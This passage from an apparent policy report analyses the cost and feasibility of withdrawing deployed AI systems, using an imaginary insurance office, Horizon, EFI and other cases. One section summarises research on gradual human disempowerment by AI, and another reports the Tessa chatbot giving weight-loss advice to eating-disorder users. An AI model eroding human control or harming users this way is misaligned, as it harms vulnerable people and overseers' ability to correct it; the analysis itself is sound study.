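Other surveys disagree about how common these reversals are. The staffing firm Robert Half found that 32 percent of American hiring managers whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI later reinstated the same or similar roles, according to Hong. Careerminds surveyed 600 human-resources professionals and found that two in three employers rehired after AI layoffs, according to People Matters. Both firms sell services to employers. Bussewitz writes that the true frequency is hard to know, and quotes Beaumont saying that companies don't always publicise a change of mind.

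Most of these employers turned back to people because AI had disappointed them, though 39 percent of the managers in Robert Half's survey cited growing demand, so their experience is a poor guide to removing an AI system that works well. When a system fails, it tends to fail early, while former staff still remember the work and other firms still employ people to do it. If a system works for ten years, firms have no reason to keep those people. Competitors adopt it too, trainees choose other careers, and the people who once did the job retire. If a court then ordered a firm to stop using the system, few of its staff would know how to do the work, and it would find few outsiders to hire.

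### When ten firms need the same people

Suppose there are ten insurance offices like the imaginary one. Each has six clerks left and needs 34 more to answer its 4,000 letters a week without the model. The region has 120 experienced clerks who could start in time. Any one office could hire its 34 without difficulty, but the ten together need 340. Once three offices have hired 34 clerks each, only 18 remain, too few for a fourth.

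Each office could honestly tell the regulator that it had a workable plan for withdrawal, and no office's withdrawal would count as practically impossible when examined alone. A regulator who read the ten plans separately would conclude that the whole industry could stop using the model next month. To find the mistake, the regulator has to add up the clerks the plans require and compare the total with the number who exist.

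Higher wages would mostly determine which three offices got the clerks. They might also bring some people out of retirement, but they could hardly produce another 220 experienced clerks in a few weeks.

The offices could do better by sharing the new clerks. Together they would have 180 clerks, who could answer 18,000 of the 40,000 letters that arrive each week. After a bidding war, three offices would answer all their letters, a fourth would answer 2,400 and the other six would answer 600 each. If the offices divided the new clerks equally, each would have 18 clerks and answer 1,800 letters. If 1,800 is enough to cover the urgent claims, all ten offices could provide a minimum service by sharing, but only four could after a bidding war.

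More notice would help further, because experienced clerks can teach. If each of the 120 trained two recruits, the region would have 360 new clerks, enough for every office to answer all its letters. But clerks answer fewer letters while they teach, so the training has to start well before the model stops.

### Why firms may have to leave together

An industry can manage withdrawals much more easily when firms make them at different times than when many firms withdraw at once. Firms are most likely to withdraw together when the same problem affects them all, such as the failure of a shared supplier, a fault in a popular model or a change in the law. A sector that relies on a few suppliers is therefore more exposed than it appears from the firms' individual plans.

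In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system as a whole, devoted its *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) report to AI. Payment Expert's *Bank of England deep dives into AI’s financial stability risks* (2025) quotes the committee's warning that relying on a small number of providers for a service could create systemic risks if something disrupts those providers.

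The Bank of England also convenes a consortium of outside experts on AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) from October record members' concern that reliance on a few providers was growing, and that AI agents might add to it because they typically run on the same few companies' models and infrastructure. A workshop also listed disruption from model updates, limited capacity and a shortage of expertise in Britain. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that by June 2026 another workshop had concluded that the concentration comes from the nature of the business, particularly in models and computing power, where there are few alternatives. These are the members' views, not the Bank's, and that workshop drew partly on a survey of its own professional network.

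Switching suppliers can fail in the same way as hiring, because capacity is limited. Suppose six of the ten insurance offices use supplier A, three use B and one uses C. If A closes and its six offices all switch to B, B's workload from these offices triples, and it may not have the computing power to serve them. B's product may also run on A's model, in which case B's customers lose their service too. An office that chose B to avoid depending on A might not find this out until A closes.

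Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected this in April 2026 and said it was running scenario analyses and simulations. The testing will focus on "herding", in which many systems react to a market in the same way. Herding is a risk from AI systems that are running, so the Bank would need a different exercise to find out how many banks could keep payments moving after losing the same model. In that exercise, the banks' fallback plans would compete for the same engineers and spare computing power.

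Emergency controls need the same scrutiny. In June 2026, one member of the consortium suggested kill switches for AI agents that drive customers' behaviour on a large scale. Using one might stop a bank run, but using it across the market would also withdraw the agents from everyone at once.

### What a state can do

A state has no larger domestic employer to hire from, but it can recruit abroad or borrow specialists from its allies. This may work well for software engineers but would work badly for tax inspectors, because a foreign inspector would first have to learn the country's tax law, and perhaps its language.

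But a state has powers that no firm has. It could order the ten insurance offices to share their clerks, or pay colleges to train new ones. It could ration the service by telling every insurer to handle flooded homes before scratched cars. It could also change the law to give offices six months to answer a complaint instead of eight weeks. These powers have limits. Parliament can extend a legal deadline quickly, but a family with water coming through the ceiling would still need help just as soon.

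A state also has more to lose. When an insurer fails, its customers can usually move to another one, but a pensioner cannot move to another country's pensions ministry. Canada had to keep paying its employees through the Phoenix pay system for years because no rival government could take over the payroll. Society can tolerate the failure of most firms but of very few public services, so a state has to plan to maintain a minimum service where a firm could close.

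### When the supplier is in another country

A state's authority over a deployment may end at its border. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. Khan moved to a Swiss email provider, and the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

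Email is easy to replace, and neither product was an AI system. The Fable 5 shutdown in June 2026 did involve a leading AI model. European users lost it the same evening because of an American order in which their governments had no part. American organisations were also the first to get Mythos 5 back. A European hospital or ministry that relied on such a model would have had no authority at home to appeal to.

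Bellanca (2026), in *When Frontiers Do Not Convert*, offers a way to describe this limit mathematically. He measures how open a country's access to a technology is by

*D* = 1 − Σ *π*ₛ*κ*ₛ.

Here *π*ₛ is the share of the country's use that passes through a particular asset *s*, such as a model or a cloud service, and *κ*ₛ is how closed that asset is, from 0 (open) to 1 (closed). *κ*ₛ reflects switching costs, contracts and whether customers can move their data. A government can lower *κ*ₛ for a domestic supplier, for instance by requiring standard interfaces, but for a foreign supplier beyond its reach, domestic policy cannot reduce *κ*ₛ below a certain level.

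Suppose 70 percent of a country's AI use passes through a foreign model with a floor of 0.8, and everything else is fully open. *D* is then at most 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, however good the country's own laws are. If the government moves half of that use to an open alternative, the limit rises to 1 − 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.72. So a state with no power over a foreign supplier can still reduce its dependence on it. Bellanca warns that dependence may instead grow by itself, because a closed system with high switching costs can attract more and more use.

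The formula is theoretical, and the numbers in this example are invented. It also doesn't account for whether the open alternative is good enough. A model whose weights a ministry has downloaded to its own computers is safe from a foreign shutdown order, but it helps only if it can do the ministry's work and the ministry has the computers and people to run it.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

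Competition can make withdrawal impossible even for a firm that has all the clerks it needs. Suppose the letter-writing model works well and costs each insurance office 0.5 million a year, while 34 clerks would cost 1.7 million. An office that goes back to clerks pays 1.2 million a year more. If its profit was 1 million, it loses 0.2 million a year. It can't simply raise its premiums, because its customers can move to nine cheaper competitors.

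If all ten offices revert, they all have the same extra cost, so customers have nowhere cheaper to go. An office with 60,000 policyholders could then cover the 1.2 million by adding 20 to each yearly premium. Withdrawal that would bankrupt an office acting alone is therefore only expensive when all ten do it.

An office that stops using the model alone can hire 34 clerks but can't afford to keep them. If all ten offices stopped together, they could afford the clerks, but they would need 340 and couldn't find that many. An agreement has to solve both problems, most obviously by setting a date far enough ahead for the 120 experienced clerks to train the rest. The offices could also stop three at a time, with those still using the model contributing to the costs of those that had already stopped. Competing insurers who made such a deal privately might break competition law, so they would probably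 need a regulator to approve or order it.

States face the same difficulty but have no regulator above them. A government that gives up AI in its armed forces may fear losing to one that doesn't, and it may have no reliable way to check whether a rival has kept its promise to stop, because software is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Many government functions aren't under this pressure, though. A country that returned its payroll or parking fines to human staff would pay more for them, but no foreign power would gain much from it. Anyone who claims that competition rules out withdrawal therefore needs to identify the competitor and what it would gain.

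### Could people lose the power to order a withdrawal?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take the argument about competition much further. They observe that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that treats its people badly enough risks strikes, lost revenue and an army that refuses orders.

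If AI systems come to do most of this work, governments and firms will have less reason to keep people content. Each firm or state replaces people to keep up with its competitors, so this can happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning it. Changes in one area also speed up changes in another. For example, companies that earn most of their money from AI can spend some of that money lobbying for laws that favour AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the institutions that govern their lives.

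This argument applies even to a country with thousands of people able to run its tax office. The country might still keep the AI system because the officials who could order its withdrawal had no reason to do so, and the citizens who wanted it withdrawn no longer had any way to make them. Under the test for practical impossibility, the country would have the resources to withdraw the system but not the authority.

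Sahoo builds on this work and estimates that safeguards such as formal ways to contest AI decisions would delay the loss of human control but not prevent it. In the simulations, the point of no return comes after 25 to 35 years with safeguards and 15 to 20 years without them. Human capacity can never grow in Sahoo's equation, so a safeguard that only slows its decline could not have prevented the loss of control.

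One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that AI systems that faithfully serve their users would help people defend themselves, by warning them early and making it easier to organise. That would help, but the people these systems serve would still compete with each other, so a system that faithfully serves a company's managers will also help them cut staff when their competitors do.

Another reply is that political influence doesn't depend only on work. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies hesitate to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the state still needs millions of other people to work, and that pensioners' votes might count for less if it needed no human workers.

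Countries rich in oil provide a partial test, because their governments can raise money without taxing their citizens much. Many are autocracies, which supports the argument. Norway is an exception, and it was already a stable democracy when it found its oil. Perhaps institutions can keep serving people whose labour they no longer need, if those people have secured their rights firmly enough beforehand. But Norway still needs human officials, doctors and soldiers, so it cannot show what would happen in a state that had replaced them all.

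For now, governments can make reluctant institutions give up an AI system. The Pentagon carried out the order to remove Claude in wartime, even though many of its users wanted to keep it. But it could switch to other AI models, so nobody has yet seen whether a government could enforce an order to have people do the work again against the same resistance.

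## Who pays when a deployment is reversed?

A government that orders people to take work back from an AI system also has to decide who pays. The total can be misleading because a reversal may involve three separate costs. The first is the cost of leaving, which includes ending the contract, getting the data out and moving to another system. The second is the cost of rebuilding a fallback, which includes hiring, training and equipping people to work without the system. The third is compensation for people the system harmed while it was running.

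Suppose the imaginary insurance office discovers that its model has been wrongly telling customers that their policies exclude burst pipes. It spends 0.2 million on ending the contract and recovering its files, 0.9 million on recruiting and training 34 clerks, and 3 million on repaying customers. Withdrawing the model cost 1.1 million, because the office would owe customers the 3 million even if it kept the model. A manager who counts compensation as a cost of withdrawal will keep the model too long, and the compensation will grow in the meantime.

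| Bill | Who decides | Who pays first | Who may pay in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving | The organisation and its supplier, through their contract | The organisation | Owners, customers (through prices) or taxpayers |
| Rebuilding a fallback | The organisation, unless a regulator requires one | The organisation, or users who go without | Customers, taxpayers or other organisations |
| Compensation | Courts, regulators or a government scheme | The people harmed, until somebody pays them | The organisation, its insurer, its supplier or taxpayers |

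Workers usually lose income before any of these costs arise, because they lose their jobs when the system is introduced. Some recover part of that loss if their employer later needs them back and has to offer better terms. With Canada's Phoenix and Denmark's EFI, taxpayers bore most of the cost because the state owned both the failed system and the service.

### When a charity lost its helpline and its chatbot

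In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, decided to close its long-running helpline. Gizmodo reported that a few full-time employees and many volunteers ran it. CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* reported that the decision came after helpline employees voted to form a union. Former staff alleged that NEDA had illegally fired them in retaliation.

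NEDA meanwhile promoted a chatbot called Tessa. Researchers had designed Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, but AI-related capabilities added later led it to give weight-loss advice, according to Michigan Public (2023). Sharon Maxwell, a body-positivity activist, described on Instagram how a conversation with it had turned to losing weight "safely and sustainably". NEDA took Tessa offline less than a week after announcing that the chatbot would replace the helpline staff (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use*). The helpline was due to close on 1 June, so users lost both services within days.

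Withdrawing Tessa was quick and probably cost NEDA very little. Rebuilding the helpline would have cost more, but it was still possible because the staff and volunteers still knew the work. NEDA had already decided to stop paying for the helpline, and withdrawing the chatbot did not oblige it to reverse that decision. The burden therefore fell on the people who would have called, who had to find help elsewhere or go without. Other helplines presumably took some of the calls at their own expense. None of this would appear in NEDA's accounts, which would show lower spending on staff.

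Anyone harmed by Tessa's advice would also have had trouble getting compensation. They would probably have had to show that the advice made their illness worse, which is hard when the illness has many causes.

### Why the Post Office kept extending Horizon

Horizon, the accounting and sales system in Britain's post offices, is ordinary software, not AI. It came into use in 1999, replacing mainly manual accounting, and its supplier later became part of Fujitsu. Horizon's faults made it look as if money was missing from branches. The Post Office blamed the subpostmasters who ran the branches, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of them.

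The Post Office wanted to end its Horizon contract with Fujitsu as early as 2013, according to Computer Weekly, but then paid IBM millions to get out of a deal for a replacement. It next tried to build a replacement itself, originally planning to spend about £200 million over three years and finish by March 2024, according to Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation*. Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued* reports that government reviewers later rated the project "currently unachievable", with its budget at £1.1 billion. The Post Office abandoned it after cost forecasts reached as much as £2 billion.

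Each failure kept the Post Office with Fujitsu for longer. According to Asian Trader, the Post Office has spent more than £600 million on bridging and extension contracts since it began looking for new suppliers in 2012. The latest extension runs from April 2026 to March 2027 and costs £41 million. Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025) warns that the company may need another 6 to 12 months after that.

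The same notice shows how a long series of extensions can pass a legal test meant to limit them. British procurement rules let a public body extend a contract without a new competition if changing supplier is impractical and the increase is no more than half of the original value. The Post Office calculated that the £41 million increase was about 4.8 percent of the original £847 million. But with all its modifications, the contract had reached £2.48 billion, nearly three times the original value, partly because of inflation. The rule measures each extension separately, so a customer that still finds it impractical to change supplier can pass the test every year.

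The notice states that it "would not be possible to simply hand this system over to another supplier". Less than a year later, the consulting firm Accenture was preparing for roughly that kind of handover. Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme* describes a "walk in and take over" exercise, in which Accenture takes on the daily running of Horizon from Fujitsu while building part of Horizon's replacement. The two statements are compatible if the notice meant that nobody could take over by March 2026. The Post Office had started looking for a new supplier only in the summer of 2025, too late to avoid the extension.

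### Who is funding the replacement?

Horton (2026) puts the contracts for leaving Horizon at £410 million before tax, with £269 million for Accenture and £141 million for OneView Commerce, which will supply the new sales system. The Post Office has also signed a third supplier, Escher. The £410 million overstates the price of the new technology because Accenture's contract lasts five years and includes running the old system. The total also excludes the money already spent on the abandoned replacement.

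Taxpayers are funding most of this. The UK government owns the Post Office, and its *Government response* (2026) confirms that the business department is paying for the technology programme. Parallel Parliament records an extra £103 million for Post Office IT, announced in December 2023. The government then proposed up to £136 million for 2025–26, and the Subsidy Advice Unit (2026), which reviews proposed subsidies, reports £291 million more for the following two years. The total of up to £530 million overlaps with the £410 million, because the grants help to pay for the contracts.

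The department considered other sources of money but concluded that private investors had no reason to fund Horizon's replacement because it would earn no commercial return, that a loan would divert the Post Office's profits into repayments, and that the Post Office could not afford the whole programme. Without the subsidy, the department expected trading to decline until the company became insolvent or needed a larger subsidy. Postmasters and customers could hardly have paid instead. Postmasters' real incomes had been falling for more than a decade, and many customers use the Post Office because they have no easy alternative.

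Compensation is a separate and much larger bill. The UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) reports that about £1,666 million had gone to more than 13,300 claimants. Lloyd (2026), in *Post Office scandal*, reported that by late October the total was over £1.7 billion and 87 percent of claims were settled. That total is about four times the value of the replacement contracts, and the Post Office would owe it even if it never replaced Horizon. Software faults caused only part of the harm, because the Post Office also told subpostmasters that nobody else was having problems and covered up the errors.

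Taxpayers are paying this bill too, at least for now. Fujitsu's European head, Paul Patterson, told MPs that the company was committed to contributing, but it had set aside nothing in its accounts, according to UK Parliament. In June 2026 a committee of MPs urged Fujitsu to make an interim payment immediately (Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*). Fujitsu's contribution was still unsettled in mid-November, judging by a headline in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

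Suing the supplier might not recover the cost of reversing a deployment. Tax Policy Associates consulted leading commercial litigators for *Do Post Office failures stop it from suing Fujitsu?* (2024), which concluded that the Post Office's own failures left little prospect of recovering the money in court. An organisation that ignores warnings about its AI system could have the same problem, because it chose to keep relying on the system, even if the supplier sold it a faulty product.

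### What the law makes suppliers pay for

The EU Data Act will remove part of the cost of leaving a provider. From 12 January 2027, providers of "data processing services" may not charge customers for switching, including for transferring their data out. Until then, they may charge no more than the switch costs them. Customers need to give no more than two months' notice to start a switch. The provider must then help and keep the service running during a transition that normally lasts up to 30 days, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible.

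The Act defines these services broadly enough to include most cloud computing and online software, so it probably covers a model that an office rents over the internet. It does not cover a model that the office has downloaded to its own computers. The ban on switching charges also exempts services built mainly for one customer, which may include some of the most deeply embedded AI systems. Ordinary fees and early termination penalties do not count as switching charges. The office can take its letters and the model's drafts, but the supplier may be able to claim trade secret protection for a version of the model it adjusted using those letters, and so keep it.

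Even where the Data Act applies fully, it does not lower staffing costs for an office that wants to return the work to people. Free data transfer saves the insurance office part of its 0.2 million expense, but none of the 0.9 million for clerks.

The EU AI Act will require providers to correct, withdraw or recall high-risk systems that break its rules. Under the timetable as changed in 2026, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the Act, "withdrawal" means keeping a system from reaching new customers, which is narrower than its meaning in this report, and "recall" means taking the system away from existing customers.

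The AI Act does not make the provider pay for whatever replaces the system. A hospital that loses a triage tool in a recall would have to seek that money through its contract or ordinary liability law. This gap is common among AI governance instruments. Of the forty that Perez surveyed from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI systems, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may restart.

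The EU's new product liability rules cover software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. They let individuals claim for injury, damaged property and destroyed data. A patient harmed by a faulty tool may therefore get compensation, but the rules do not cover the wages of the nurses who take over the tool's work.

How much each side pays therefore depends largely on the contract. A customer can require the supplier to give long notice, hand over data in a usable format and help a successor take over, at a price agreed in advance. The Post Office added such terms to the Horizon contract late in its life, including access to some of Fujitsu's intellectual property and help with an orderly transfer, but it would have had more bargaining power in 1999. Suppliers also commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. If the insurance office pays 0.5 million a year for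 its model, that limit would cover less than half of the 1.1 million it needs to leave and rebuild.

When a government orders the withdrawal, firms that had no part in the dispute may have to pay for it. Defense Secretary Hegseth's order against Anthropic in February 2026 also barred military contractors from doing business with the company, according to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026). The law firm McCarter reported that many agencies and contractors had received no formal guidance beyond the president's social media posts. American contractors can often claim more money when the government formally changes their work, but a social media post is a weak basis for such a claim. A federal court then blocked enforcement of the ban, according to Taft's *Federal Court Enjoins Trump Administration's Anthropic Ban for Government Contractors*. Contractors that had already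 removed Claude may have paid for a change they did not yet have to make.

### Why a firm drops skills that its whole industry needs

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone outside the decision that caused it. An insurance office that dismisses its last experienced clerks saves their wages, but it also shrinks the pool of people other offices could hire, and it pays nothing for that.

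Suppose one of the ten insurance offices could spend 200,000 a year to keep four clerks in practice. Each year there is a 10 percent chance that a shared fault forces all ten offices to stop using their models. If that happened, the four clerks could train others and save the industry 5 million. Keeping them therefore has an expected value of 500,000 a year, well above their cost. But if the benefit is spread evenly, the office that employs them gets only a tenth of it, or 50,000 a year. It would lose 150,000 a year by keeping them, so it lets them go, and the other nine offices make the same calculation.

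Let *c* be the yearly cost of keeping a skill, *q* the yearly chance of needing it, *B* its benefit to the whole industry if it is needed, and *s* the employer's share of that benefit. The industry gains from keeping the skill if *qB* > *c*, but the employer gains only if *sqB* > *c*. When *s* is small, employers will drop many skills that are worth keeping to the industry.

The office could profit from its clerks in a crisis by charging the other nine for training, which would raise *s*. But the clerks could resign and sell their help themselves, and they would then receive most of the profit. In theory, workers who expected such a windfall might pay to keep up their own skills, but few people would spend years practising for a job that might never exist again, especially if a regulator would probably cap their fees in an emergency.

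Keeping human skills in practice is much easier when people use them anyway. Waymo's rivals don't have to pay anyone to keep driving, because millions of people drive every day. The skills most at risk are specialised ones that nobody practises outside the industry, such as settling disputed insurance claims or maintaining a bank's payment rules.

### When being hard to remove pays

A firm has even less reason to maintain a fallback if it expects the government to rescue it. If the insurance office expects the state to cover its 1.1 million bill after a failure, its owners will see every clerk kept in reserve as wasted money. Banks had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, because their creditors expected governments to save the largest ones.

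The Post Office case shows why governments find it hard to refuse to pay. The department concluded in its assessment that doing nothing was unfeasible, because losing the main trading platform would hurt thousands of postmasters and the communities they serve. The Subsidy Advice Unit was not fully satisfied with the case for the new scheme and asked for better evidence that the amount was the minimum necessary and a clearer explanation of why this was not a rescue of an ailing company. It also noted that the scheme was one of ten requests concerning financial help for the Post Office since October 2023.

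Suppliers can also benefit from being hard to remove. Fujitsu won £450 million of British government contracts in a recent twelve-month period despite the Horizon scandal, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu's roots in government go too deep*. An AI company whose models ran a country's benefit payments could expect government help if it ran short of money, so it might prefer to build tools that are difficult to replace.

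There is little sign that either the Post Office or Fujitsu planned for Horizon to become entrenched. The Post Office tried several times to leave and failed. By 2024 Fujitsu wanted to leave too. DatacenterDynamics reported that the company had told the government it would not support Horizon after March 2025 unless the Post Office had a credible plan to move off it. Fujitsu was still under contract more than a year later, so entrenchment can also burden a supplier once its product becomes an embarrassment.

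A government can weaken the incentive by rescuing the service but not its owners. It could take over a failed supplier's models, keep them running long enough to move customers elsewhere, and let the shareholders lose their investment. This works less well when the state is the owner, as with the Post Office, because taxpayers then pay in either case.

### Could AI users set money aside in advance?

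Nuclear power and mining also create costs that fall due after the profits have ended. Governments often require operators in both industries to provide for those costs while they still have an income.

American nuclear operators must show that they can pay to dismantle their reactors. Most build up a trust fund separate from the company's own money, so the money should still be there if the company goes bankrupt. They report on the fund to the regulator every two years.

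Money set aside in advance may not be enough. Britain has a fund for decommissioning the nuclear power stations that the French company EDF now owns. In 2022 the National Audit Office reported that the estimated cost of decommissioning the older gas-cooled reactors had almost doubled since 2004–05, to £23.5 billion. Much of the fund had also been earning low interest in a government account. Taxpayers had to add £10.7 billion. In Germany, nuclear companies paid about €24 billion into a public fund in 2017, including a premium for the risk of higher costs, and the state took over responsibility for storing their waste. The companies still pay to dismantle their own plants, but taxpayers will pay if storage costs more than the fund can cover.

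Mining regulators often use bonds. A 1977 American law requires a coal company to guarantee the cost of restoring the land before it starts digging, and the company gets the guarantee back once it has done the work. But some states accepted "self-bonds", which were little more than promises from companies that looked financially strong. These offered the least protection when a company went bankrupt, which is when regulators most needed it. Alpha, Arch and Peabody, three of the largest coal producers, had more than $2 billion of self-bonds outstanding when they went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. The companies replaced most of these with firmer guarantees during the bankruptcies, so the public avoided much of the potential loss.

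An AI version could work similarly. The bank that replaced its old payment rules with a model might have to set aside 12 million, the cost of rebuilding those rules at the normal pace. It would get the money back if it kept a working fallback, which would give it a reason to keep one. As self-bonding shows, the money should be out of the bank's reach, because the bank may need its fallback when it is also short of cash.

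Setting the amount would be much harder than for a reactor, because the bank may never have to withdraw its model. Every reactor eventually closes, and engineers can measure its radioactive parts. A fair yearly premium for covering the 12 million would be about 120,000 if the chance of an order to withdraw is 1 percent a year, or 1.2 million if the chance is 10 percent. Nobody has enough experience of such orders to say which figure is closer.

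The cost also rises as the fallback decays, so the regulator would have to keep revising the amount. If one company insured many banks, a fault in a popular model could lead all of them to claim at once. Much of the money would then go on higher fees as the banks competed for the same few engineers.

A regulator would also have to decide who provides the bond. The bank knows most about its own fallback, but the supplier has more control over whether the model stays available. If suppliers had to provide the bond, Anthropic or Google could probably afford one that would keep a small competitor out of the market. Banks would then have fewer models to switch to.

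## What does it cost to keep withdrawal possible?

A bond pays for rebuilding a fallback that an organisation has already lost. The organisation could instead keep the fallback working, which means paying every year for something it may never use.

Suppose the bank that replaced its payment rules with a model had kept the old rules engine, at a cost of 2 million a year for engineers, licences and updates, and has a 5 percent chance each year of having to stop using the model. If withdrawing without the engine would cost *X* more than withdrawing with it, the engine saves an average of 0.05 × *X* a year, so it is worth keeping if *X* is more than 2 million / 0.05 = 40 million. Nine months of blocked wages and rent could easily cost a large bank more than that. A small bank whose customers could all move to a competitor might lose only 10 million, and would do better without the engine.

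This assumes the engine would work when the bank needed it. If the chance of that is only 50%, the threshold doubles to 80 million, so a bank that never tests its engine may be wasting the 2 million.

### Paying to wait for information

Sometimes a fallback is worth keeping even when this sum favors dropping it, because more information may be coming. Arrow and Fisher gave the same reason for leaving a forest standing in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He found that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

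"Quasi-option value" is economists' term for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD explains that it arises only when the outcome is uncertain and there is a chance to learn more.

All three conditions could hold for the bank. Suppose withdrawing without the rules engine would cost it an extra 30 million. If the chance of having to withdraw is 5 percent a year, the engine saves an average of 1.5 million a year and costs 2 million, so the bank would scrap it. But a regulator is reviewing payment models and will announce its decision in a year. If the decision is strict, the yearly chance of having to withdraw will be 9 percent from then on, and if it is lenient, 1 percent. The two decisions are equally likely, so the average is 5 percent.

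After a strict decision, the engine would save 2.7 million a year, or 0.7 million more than it costs. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that yearly gain is worth 7 million. After a lenient decision, the bank would scrap the engine and lose nothing further. Keeping it for the year of waiting costs 0.5 million more than it saves, but gives the bank an even chance of gaining the 7 million, worth 3.5 million on average. The bank's average net gain is 3 million at the end of the year, or about 2.7 million in today's money.

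If the bank could rebuild the engine in a week, it could scrap the engine now and respond to the decision when it came. If no decision were coming, the bank would lose 0.5 million a year by keeping the engine and gain nothing from waiting. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the general result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later.

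### What different fallbacks can do

An organisation can keep withdrawal possible in several ways, and they solve different problems.

| Means | Dependence it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retained staff | Scale, and skill if they keep practising | Expensive at the AI system's present volume |
| Regular work without AI | Skill | A few practised people can't do all the work |
| Rehearsed switch-offs | Neither directly, but they show how serious both are | They test only what the drill covers |
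| Older systems kept running | Scale, including speed | Rules and data formats go out of date |
| Interchangeable suppliers | Neither, but they make substitution easier | No help with reversion |

Interchangeable suppliers are probably the easiest to arrange. Shelby recommends putting a layer of software between a firm's applications and the model, so the firm can replace the model without rebuilding everything else. This makes switching models quicker, but it doesn't help an office that has to go back to using clerks.

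Retained staff help with reversion, but keeping all 34 extra clerks would cost the office 1.7 million a year and leave little reason to have the model. If 1,800 letters a week is an acceptable minimum, the office needs only 18 clerks, 12 more than it has. They would cost 0.6 million a year. With a 5 percent yearly chance of having to withdraw, they are worth it if they would prevent a loss of more than 12 million. (They could do other useful work in the meantime, which would lower the real cost.)

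Those clerks also have to stay in practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) lists some methods that institutions use, such as AI-free settings, a minimum number of cases that trainees handle alone before they get access to AI, and asking staff to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. The paper's own contribution is a mathematical model of which workers get the practice. In the model, a firm that wants only a fallback gives most of it to its least skilled workers, who have the most to learn and are the cheapest to train to a useful standard. When workers can easily change jobs, the firm may favour its most skilled workers instead, because a job that builds skill helps to attract them. A firm could therefore have a good AI-free training scheme and still have many staff who can't do the work without AI.

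Nobody knows how much practice is enough. In Park and colleagues' simulation, one AI-free day in five left people with 92 percent more capability than the baseline, though still under a third of full capability. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, gives a formula for the smallest share of work in which people must stay engaged to keep their skill constant:

*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*).

Here *π* is how often the AI fails, *γ* is how fast unused skill fades and *φ* is how fast people learn from failures. Under the formula, people need more practice when the AI fails less often. It gives 75 percent for software development, where Bauer assumes the AI fails in 30 percent of cases, and 92 percent for radiology, where he assumes 10 percent.

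That would cancel most of the benefit of using AI. But the formula assumes that people learn only when the AI fails, and an employer can train them at other times, for instance by giving them old cases with known answers. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, took his rates from published evidence on each occupation and did not measure how quickly anyone's skill faded.

### How pilots and reactor operators stay in practice

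Aviation and nuclear power have had rules about practice for much longer. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration noticed more errors in manual flying and encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand during ordinary flights and training. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes how government auditors checked on this in 2016. They found that the agency had no process for making sure that pilots who rely on automation could still fly well by hand, and had limited means of finding out how often they flew manually.

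American rules for nuclear reactor operators are stricter. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Every licence holder also takes an annual operating test and practises specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

Some evidence supports requiring recent practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots and found that recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. The result is observational, so perhaps better pilots also choose to practise more. Still, it suggests that an employer shouldn't rely on a clerk's twenty years of service if the clerk spent the last five only checking the model's drafts.

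Gan and Gan would set the amount of practice by results instead of hours. An organisation would first decide what share of errors its staff must be able to catch without AI, then plant known errors in otherwise sound work and count how many the staff found. It would also have to count false alarms, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

Organisations also need to hold more skill than the minimum, because training takes time. If skill fades by 10 percent a month and new training takes four months to have any effect, staff who start exactly at the required level will be at 73 percent of it by the fourth month. To stay above it throughout, they have to start about 37 percent higher (1 / 0.9³ = 1.372). Retraining people only after the AI system has gone does not help the customers they serve in those first months.

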